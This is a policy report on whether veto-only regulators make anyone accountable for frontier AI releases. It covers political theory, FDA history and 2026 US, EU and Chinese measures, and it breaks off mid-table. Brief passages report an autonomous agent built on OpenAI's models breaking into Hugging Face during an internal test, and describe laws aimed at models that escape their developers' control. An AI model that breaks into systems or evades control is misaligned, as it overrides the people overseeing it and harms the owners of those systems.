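# Whether a regulator that can only block AI releases keeps anyone accountable for them

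## What a power to refuse is, and what accountability requires

A government can control a risky product by requiring producers to get permission before they sell it. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence give, or would give, a public agency similar power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Often the agency gets only a power to refuse, which this report calls veto-only power. It can keep a model off the market, but it cannot propose, design or release one. The company that trains the model (its developer) still decides what to build, when to offer it and with what safeguards.

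When a regulator can only block releases, it is hard to say who answers for the result. If a released model does harm, the developer can reply that the agency allowed it, and the agency can reply that it neither built the model nor asked for it. If the agency refuses a model that would have done a lot of good, perhaps nobody complains, because nobody knows what they missed. Political theorists have worked on parts of this problem since the eighteenth century. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced it since 1938, when Congress first required companies to send it evidence of a new drug's safety before selling the drug.

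Suppose a company has trained a model that writes and runs code without supervision. It wants to sell access to any business from 1 March, with a filter that rejects requests for help breaking into other people's computers. An agency has the power to block the release.

### What the agency can do

The company made nearly every choice in that example. Originating a release means proposing it and choosing its content, timing and safeguards, and here the company picked the date, the customers and the filter. If it had shelved the model, the agency would have had nothing to decide.

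How much a power to refuse is worth depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. Under prior approval, a release must wait until the agency says yes. Under a power to object, it goes ahead unless the agency acts. American drug law has had both, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Amendments in 1962 required an affirmative decision instead, within 180 days or whatever period the review needed. The choice between the two systems determines who is harmed by a weak agency, because one with too few staff or a timid director blocks every release under prior approval and none under a power to object.

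A refusal can stop only what a company asks permission to do. In September 1960, under the older rule, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that other firms were selling in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it on the small amount of clinical evidence the company had sent, despite heavy pressure from the firm. If the agency had let the 60 days run out, Merrell could have sold the drug. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked it to severe birth defects. But Merrell had already distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients, some of them pregnant, without the agency's knowledge. The FDA later identified 17 American cases of thalidomide-linked birth defects and had to run a nationwide programme to recover the supplies.

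An agency may have powers besides approving or refusing a release. It could grant a conditional approval, which holds only if the developer makes stated changes or accepts stated limits. In the example, the agency could approve the model on the condition that the developer sells it only to customers whose identity it has checked. The agency could also write a general standard before anyone applies, so that every code-writing model has to pass the same test. And it could have a power of recall, which lets it order a model off the market after release.

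Drug regulators combine several of these. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a decision based on the test data, and argues that it is much more than a veto. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than a firm would set for itself, so firms test more. A firm with new products on the way also has reason to behave well, because the same agency will judge them. After approval, the regulator can still demand new warnings on the label or remove the drug. The power to remove a product may work less well for AI. If a developer has let anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a recall order cannot remove the copies.

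Other rules include no veto. For example, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not require government approval.

### Where refusing ends and designing begins

The French political theorist Montesquieu's 1748 distinction between the power to enact and the power to prevent helps to sort these powers. (The old English translation has "resolving" and "rejecting".) He draws it in *Spirit of the Laws*, book XI, chapter 6, where he describes a constitution in which king, nobles and commons hold one another back. Those with the power to enact can ordain something on their own authority or amend what others have ordained, while those with the power to prevent can only annul what others have resolved, as the tribunes could in Rome.

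Montesquieu wanted nobles to have only the power to prevent where they stood to gain from corruption. They would be able to reject a tax law, for example, but not write one. He thought the king needed a veto to protect his own office but, according to Vile (1998) in *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, should not "enter positively" into making laws. A similar argument supports a veto-only AI agency, because an agency that also designed models would be judging its own work.

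Conditional approval does not fit neatly under either refusing or enacting. Montesquieu counts amending as enacting, so an agency that approves a release only for vetted customers has helped to write it. Its part is limited because the company can reject the terms and keep the model in house, whereas a legislature can pass an amended bill over its author's protests. Setting general standards is more clearly a form of enacting. Few real agencies therefore hold only a veto, and the more an agency writes into the terms of a release, the weaker its excuse that the release was somebody else's idea.

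Montesquieu makes a remark in the chapter that bears directly on that excuse. A person who can only reject may also approve, he writes, but the approval "passes for no more than a declaration" that he will not use his right of rejecting. On that view, the agency vouches for nothing when it says yes. This describes a power to object fairly well but describes prior approval badly, because there the company cannot lawfully go ahead without the yes. The 1962 drug law also required substantial evidence that a drug was safe and effective, and an agency that has weighed such evidence and approved the drug cannot easily claim that it merely stood aside.

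Montesquieu worried that powers balanced in this way might settle into "repose or inaction", and answered that the course of human affairs would force them to move. Vile treats this as a dismissal of the problem, and it would be a poor answer for an AI agency, because nothing need force the agency to decide. If it does nothing, a release that needs prior approval stays blocked, while one the agency can only object to goes ahead.

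### What it takes to be accountable

Montesquieu denied the legislature any right to stop the executive, but he gave it the right to examine how the executive had carried out the laws. He was already treating the power to stop someone as separate from the power to call them to account. Grant and Keohane (2005) make this distinction explicit in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. Checks and balances prevent abuses by requiring several institutions to cooperate before an action can be taken. Accountability always works after the fact, though fear of it may change behaviour beforehand. In the US Constitution, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is an accountability mechanism.

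*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is the usual starting point for explaining how accountability works. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior, and the consequences might be a fine, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from simply providing information. A company that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable, because nobody in particular has to read the report and the company does not have to answer anyone who does.

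Bovens also lists a forum's veto among the possible consequences. This seems to contradict Grant and Keohane, but most of the conflict disappears when the veto responds to past conduct. Suppose the company files its test results, and the agency questions its engineers, finds the tests careless and refuses the release. This meets every part of Bovens's definition, and the refusal is a consequence of how the company tested. But a veto cannot be a consequence of what the model does to people after approval, because the agency gave up the veto when it approved the release. Prior approval can therefore make a developer answer for how it prepared a release, but it leaves the effects of the release to other arrangements.

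Being accountable for something also differs from having caused it. If the agency approves the model and a customer uses it to wreck a hospital's records, both the company and the agency contributed, since either could have prevented the release. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability takes more than establishing the facts and assigning causality. Someone must also apply standards to the conduct and be able to sanction it. Liability, a court-enforced duty to pay for harm, overlaps with accountability but is not the same. A developer might settle a lawsuit without explaining what it did, and an agency head might lose their job after a hostile hearing without paying anyone.

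In the example, the relations that matter are these:

- The developer answers to the regulator, for its tests, its safeguards and its honesty.
- The developer answers to injured people, usually through a court.
- The regulator answers to the legislature, and through it to the public.

Grant and Keohane's distinction between models of accountability explains why these relations rest on different grounds. In their delegation model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, as an agency does to the legislature that created it. In their participation model, the powerful answer to those whom their actions affect. The developer's relation to the hospital is closer to the participation model, since the hospital did not appoint the developer.

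Many people in each organisation work on a decision, and Bovens describes how hard it can be for an outsider to find out who contributed what. He calls this the problem of many hands. Courts and auditors often get round it by treating the whole organisation as one actor.

### Four outcomes

Here, a model counts as dangerous if its release would do more harm than good, and safe otherwise. Real models are dangerous by degrees and to some people more than others, but this rough division gives four outcomes, since either kind of model can be released or blocked. Different people could be questioned about each outcome.

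| Outcome | Verdict in hindsight | Who could have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model, released | Right, perhaps by luck | The developer to the agency for its tests; the agency to the legislature for how it decided |
| Dangerous model, released | Wrongful approval | The developer to injured people and to the agency; the agency to the legislature and public |
| Safe model, refused | Wrongful refusal | The agency to the legislature and public; the developer too, if it sent poor evidence |
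| Dangerous model, refused | Right | The developer to the agency for what it proposed; the agency to the legislature for its reasons |

*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, classes approving a drug that lacks real safety or efficacy as a Type I error and failing to approve a safe or effective drug as a Type II error. An AI regulator can make either error by doing nothing. If models need prior approval, a model the regulator never reviews stays blocked, but if the regulator only has a power to object, that model is released. Accountability for such a regulator therefore has to cover inaction, as it does in the definition Grant and Keohane adopt, on which people answer for their "action or inaction".

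The verdicts come from hindsight, which is a bad guide to who deserves blame. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports an argument by Carpenter and Ting, who study the FDA, that approving a drug that is later withdrawn is not necessarily a regulatory error. If the approval process could not have detected the harm, and the regulator looked for it properly, the regulator may have done its job. Likewise, an agency that approves a model without reviewing it has decided badly even if the model turns out to be harmless.

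In practice, blame does not follow these distinctions closely. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official, on the swine flu vaccine of 1976. The vaccine worked, but it temporarily paralysed a small number of patients, a side effect nobody knew about when the FDA approved it. By Miller's account, developers and regulators alike went through punishing hearings and press coverage. David Graham, an FDA scientist who spoke out against his own agency over the painkiller Vioxx, says in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* that the drug probably killed nearly 60,000 people. He argues that the FDA shared responsibility, yet Congress was not holding it accountable. Graham had testified to a Senate committee, so a forum existed and was hearing evidence. His complaint seems to have been that the FDA faced no consequences. Both men were arguing a case,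 and two episodes cannot show how often regulators answer for approvals. They do suggest that an agency can be punished when it made no avoidable mistake and escape punishment when it is accused of a grave one.

### Why a bad refusal is hard to see

Thalidomide left 17 identifiable American cases of a rare and unmistakable defect, but a wrongful refusal leaves no such list. In an interview that Econlib reproduces, the economist Milton Friedman said that if drug officials turn down a drug that might have saved millions, "nobody's going to know about those millions of lives". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks of every approval announcement how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. The institute campaigns against regulation, and its question is loaded because the review also protects patients from drugs that fail it.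 The question is still fair, but it can be answered only because the agency eventually approved the drug. When a product never comes out, nobody collects the data that would show how much harm its absence did.

The difficulty is probably worse for a general-purpose model. A drug treats a particular disease, and the patients who have it can be counted. The code-writing model in the example might have found security holes for a bank or saved a small charity the cost of a programmer, and neither would ever learn that it had lost anything. The developer would know it had lost sales and could complain loudly.

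Drug companies, however, have tended not to disclose the FDA's reasons for refusing a drug. The FDA sends a "complete response letter" when it declines to approve an application in its present form, and for a long time it did not publish these letters while applications were pending. According to a July 2025 FDA announcement, a 2015 analysis by FDA researchers found that companies announcing a refusal left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had asked for a new clinical trial, companies did not mention the request about 40% of the time.

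Companies disclosed even less about refusals to open a review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these refusals. Applicants had disclosed the existence of only 16 letters, and only 35 of the 644 reasons the agency gave. Because 84.5% of the reasons concerned scientific deficiencies, not every refusal should be treated as the regulator's doing. When a good product is refused because its maker submitted bad evidence, the maker also owes an explanation.

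This kind of invisibility comes from a rule that a regulator can change. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would release future complete response letters promptly after issuing them, and it published 89 earlier letters from pending or withdrawn applications. Publication lets outsiders see the agency's reasons and the company's deficiencies. It does not supply the missing patients, and by Bovens's standard it is not accountability until some forum can demand a reply.

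An actual law passes the test of accountability if, for each of the four outcomes in the table, it names an actor who must explain the outcome and a forum that can question and judge that actor, and makes it possible for the actor to suffer consequences. This includes the outcomes where nothing visibly went wrong.

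## Powers to block AI models that governments hold or propose

As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States sets up a procedure for approving or refusing frontier models. But in June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline for eighteen days, and OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview at officials' request. Members of Congress now want to write a power to block models into law, but they disagree about much of it, including what should happen to a model while officials decide. The European Union and China already have their own powers, and a committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release.

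### What the United States did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) summarises its central provision, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer that takes part submits its model for a classified test of the model's ability to attack computer systems. If the model scores above a threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government gets access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it early. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the order sets no criteria for the choice.

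The order gives the agencies no power to refuse a release. Section 3 expressly disclaims authority for mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one set the window at 90 days. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version relies on incentives to take part and has no statutory enforcement. This arrangement is weaker even than a power to object, because a developer can release its model on day 31 whatever the agencies think of it, and a developer that never joins doesn't have to wait at all.

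The order may still give officials some leverage. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a government role in choosing early partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Department of Defense had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

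Ten days after Trump signed the order, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline until 30 June. Export controls govern the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, and Congress did not design them to decide whether a model is safe to sell to an American hospital. They still worked as a veto, though more like a recall than a refusal, because they cut off access that Anthropic had already given. Although the order disclaims licensing, the government can still use older powers to block models.

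OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. The company could formally have declined the government's request to limit the release, but a government that can take a competitor's models offline can influence a company through requests, even without a veto. If the narrow release harmed someone, they would have no formal decision to challenge, and OpenAI could point to the officials' request while the officials pointed to OpenAI's choice.

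The agencies finished the review framework at the start of August, roughly on schedule. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration had called the meeting to end confusion about the rules, yet Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found discontent among labs that had not attended. In September a coalition of groups asked for the text. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress needed to see it while writing their own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. The second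 point bears directly on accountability, because outsiders cannot tell whether an agency followed a procedure they have never read.

Later in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. It is voluntary and mostly concerns internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance. Auditors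 under the accord can report a dangerous model but have no power to stop it.

Review is formally voluntary but has been less so in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new Senate bill that requires approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". That description goes further than the text of the June order supports, but it is reasonable for what happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

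### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. They took it from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. The draft's core became a bill within seven weeks, a speed that impressed a commentator who had just praised the draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). In September the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

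Section 8 of the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model before or after its release. The bill does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. To issue an order, the Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that it will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from its developer's or user's control.

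If the Secretary came to believe that the code-writing model made by the company in the previous section could shut down hospital networks by itself, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order on the strength of a preliminary determination. Ordinarily the company must first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip all this if the risk is too close, but must explain why in writing.
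2. Within three days the Secretary sends the order, and the preliminary reasons for it, to four committees of Congress.
3. Within ten days the company may apply for an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it.
4. The Secretary has to decide within 30 days of the application.
5. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons.
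6. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that moment.

If the company and the Secretary both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days for the final order. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order to restart the period unless the facts have materially changed. This design is unusual compared with a drug refusal, which can last indefinitely without further action. Here, inaction favours the developer both at the start and every 90 days.

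During the provisional stage, however, the company can appeal to almost nobody outside the department. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, and courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the company can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The public may also learn little in the first 45 days, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions for trade secrets and security, but need not publish provisional orders.

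The power extends further into a company's internal work than a drug regulator's does. An order can cover development and internal use as well as release. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers versions that anyone makes by modifying the model's weights, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

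The Secretary's order can restrict a model only for particular customers, uses or channels, or only while specified safeguards are missing. In the example, the order could bar sales to customers whose identity the company has not checked and allow other sales. If some correction would remove the danger, the order must describe it. This is nearly the conditional approval described earlier, except that the Secretary sets the conditions after the company has made its own choices, and only when the danger is extreme.

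Most models that do more harm than good would never meet this very high standard, because they do their harm in many small incidents rather than one disaster. The Secretary would have no power to stop these models, and so could hardly be held accountable for failing to. Section 8 also does not require the Secretary to weigh what users lose when a model goes offline. Elsewhere, the bill requires that comparison of "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the government would license to assess the largest developers. They must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

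Section 8 would also be the only way for any part of the government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could challenge any other attempt in court. This looks like a response to the June export controls, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The clause applies only to actions taken wholly or substantially because of that risk, so an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology out of foreign hands, might escape it. A court would have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

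The bill's future now depends on a revision, which Trahan summarized section by section on 19 November. The July text would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers in several areas, including risk disclosure and outside audits. The revision would keep state laws that protect people more and override only weaker ones. No bill text had followed as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. They add that Obernolte has not formally signed on, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

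### Permission before release, and evaluators inside the company

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of an AI safety package, according to a release from his office carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's default. Like Trahan's bill, Schiff's would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

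Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the bill on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would cover models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and minimum requirements that states may add to. Maloy supports the bill because she thinks developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. That puts the burden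 on the company, whereas section 8 of the FRONTIER Act puts it on the Secretary.

One clause in the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, much more than a power to refuse. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. The clause is closer to what Montesquieu called enacting than to preventing, because an agency that sets the speed of development helps decide what the company builds.

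Hashim calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but thinks its biggest problem is timing. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the SAFE AI Act would in practice be an emergency-order law, much like the FRONTIER Act.

### Proposals that let the clock or a judge decide

Anthropic's draft bill gives the final decision to a federal judge. Politico obtained the confidential text in October, and Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating the proposals. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. These thresholds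 match the FRONTIER Act's, but the bill covers fewer causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each company periodically. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

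Whether a judge or a Secretary decides on a block matters most in the first weeks. Under section 8, the model goes offline before the case is argued. If officials have to persuade a judge first, the model stays available while they argue, unless the judge grants a quick interim order. So the same mistake about the evidence harms the company under section 8 and the public when a judge must approve the block.

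Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The June episode supports his argument somewhat, because the executive branch stopped Anthropic's own models without any such test. That episode also gives Anthropic an obvious interest in a high bar for blocking models and in an outside judge, though a judge might be a good idea for other reasons. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that seems broader than the October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements, including independent testing with government authority to block models that fail, evaluators with "employee-like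 access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Other proposals give the government a deadline to block a release. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review with one possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law had the same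 default, with a 60-day deadline for the FDA.

A June framework titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* goes further in the developer's favour. It would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI ran late. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of the framework (2026) concludes that the evaluation requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A government could therefore weaken the requirement by understaffing CAISI, without repealing it.

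What a rule covers can matter as much as who decides. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill seems not to cover the breach that prompted it, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and only to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but a breach of that size would probably not have met its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

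### Europe, China and OpenAI's own committee

The European Union's AI Act lets companies put general-purpose models on the market without prior approval. Under Article 93, the European Commission can then request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers satisfactory commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Although Article 93 calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.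 Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

The EU can therefore recall a model, and the threshold is lower than the imminent catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act requires. But the EU AI Act mainly covers models on the European market. A company that uses its own model only for internal work that doesn't affect other people's rights is generally exempt. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

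China requires permission in practice, though it calls the procedure a filing. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices. The accompanying technical standard requires a developer to compile a large bank of test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions that it ought not to answer. Many of these questions concern political content, so a refusal to register a model in China may have little to do with danger in the American bills' sense. Companies that develop or use a model without offering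 it to the public in China do not need to register it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block releases from inside the company. In 2024 the board made it an independent oversight committee that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware under which the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee does not train models or choose launch dates, so its power is close to a veto. It also has much easier access to the people and the evidence than an outside agency would. It is less clear whether the committee answers to anyone outside OpenAI. Attorneys general can enforce the company's commitments, but no law gives the public a right to know that the committee approved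 a particular model, or why.

### The powers compared

The table compares the standing procedures. It leaves out the June export controls, which were a single action and not a way of reviewing releases. A dash means the accounts cited above give no detail on that point.

| Power | Who starts the matter | What silence means | Evidence required | Who decides | Duration | Can it set conditions? | Internal use | Court review |
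|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Developer, by volunteering | Release goes ahead | Classified test, only to decide which models qualify | Developer | Up to 30 days' access | Only a shared choice of early partners | No | No refusal to review |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce, sometimes after a verifier's referral | Release goes ahead | Imminent catastrophic risk: a preliminary determination, then a written finding | Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Yes | Yes | Only after a final order |
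| MONITOR Act | Developer, by applying | No release | Assessment by verification organisations | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | — | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Secretary of Commerce | — | Yes, including limits on capability growth | Yes | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, then the Commerce Department | Release goes ahead | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties, from three causes | Federal judge | — | — | Covers "use" as well as release | A court decides from the start |
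| American AI Security Act | Developer, by giving the NSA access | Release goes ahead after the deadline | NSA review of cyber and weapons capabilities | NSA, through recommendations | 30 days, plus 30 | Yes | No | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | System keeps running | A reportable incident | Department of Homeland Security | — | Slowdown or shutdown | No | — |
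| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | Model stays on the market | For risk measures, serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk | Commission | No fixed limit | Yes, and it can make commitments binding | Mostly no | EU courts |
| China's registration (in force) | Provider, by filing | No public release | Security assessment and content tests | Cyberspace Administration | Until registration | In practice, through revisions | No | — |
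| OpenAI's committee (in force) | Company leadership, by briefing it | Release goes ahead | No fixed standard | Committee | Until it is satisfied | Yes | Mainly concerns releases | No set route |

Under most of these procedures, a model can be released if the regulator does nothing. The clear exceptions are China's registration, which already operates, and the MONITOR Act, which is days old. Powers that let a regulator act quickly also tend to be hard to challenge early. The Secretary under the FRONTIER Act can stop a model the same day, and no ordinary court can intervene for up to 45 days. Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court first, which is slower.

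### Where the proposals stand

None of the American bills has passed either chamber. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before that date. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require a federal charter for AI companies and approval before the release of high-risk systems, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it is a legislative framework and not yet a bill.

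Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They will have enough votes to pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority hold up most legislation. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the AI industry. To override his veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

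California may act sooner. Its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended that the state be able to order an AI model's shutdown in an emergency, keep the large companies under continuous independent evaluation, and cap the computing power they use for AI research done by AI. Wiblin, who is campaigning for these proposals, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they are much stronger than anything he has seen from another government. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on them. They are not yet law, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

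## Why the developer still shapes what is released

At the end of June, the US Commerce Department let Anthropic's Fable 5 back online after the company had designed and added new safeguards. Officials decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Most of the powers in the table above divide the work in roughly this way. Someone who can only accept or refuse an offer is at a disadvantage against the person who writes it. A model from political science shows how large the disadvantage is and what it depends on.

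### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

The model began with local taxes. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. If residents reject it, the district gets an amount set by law, which can be zero. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) assume that officials want the largest budget they can get and know what the voters want. Voters cannot amend the proposal, so a majority will pass any budget it prefers to the fallback. Officials therefore propose the largest budget that will pass, and they can ask for more when the fallback is worse.

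One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. That makes little sense as planning, because once a new bridge is worth building, the state of the old one doesn't change how big the new one should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would have preferred a cheaper design to the one they approve.

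The same reasoning applies to an AI release. Suppose a model's safeguards are rated from 0, meaning none, to 10, meaning so strict that the model is barely useful. The developer wants 2, because safeguards annoy customers but a disaster would hurt the company too. The regulator wants 7. Each loses one point for every step away from what it wants. If the regulator refuses the release, it loses 4 points because the public goes without the model. It will therefore accept 3, where it also loses 4, or anything stricter, so the developer offers 3.

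| What a refusal costs the regulator | What it will accept | What the developer offers |
|---|---|---|
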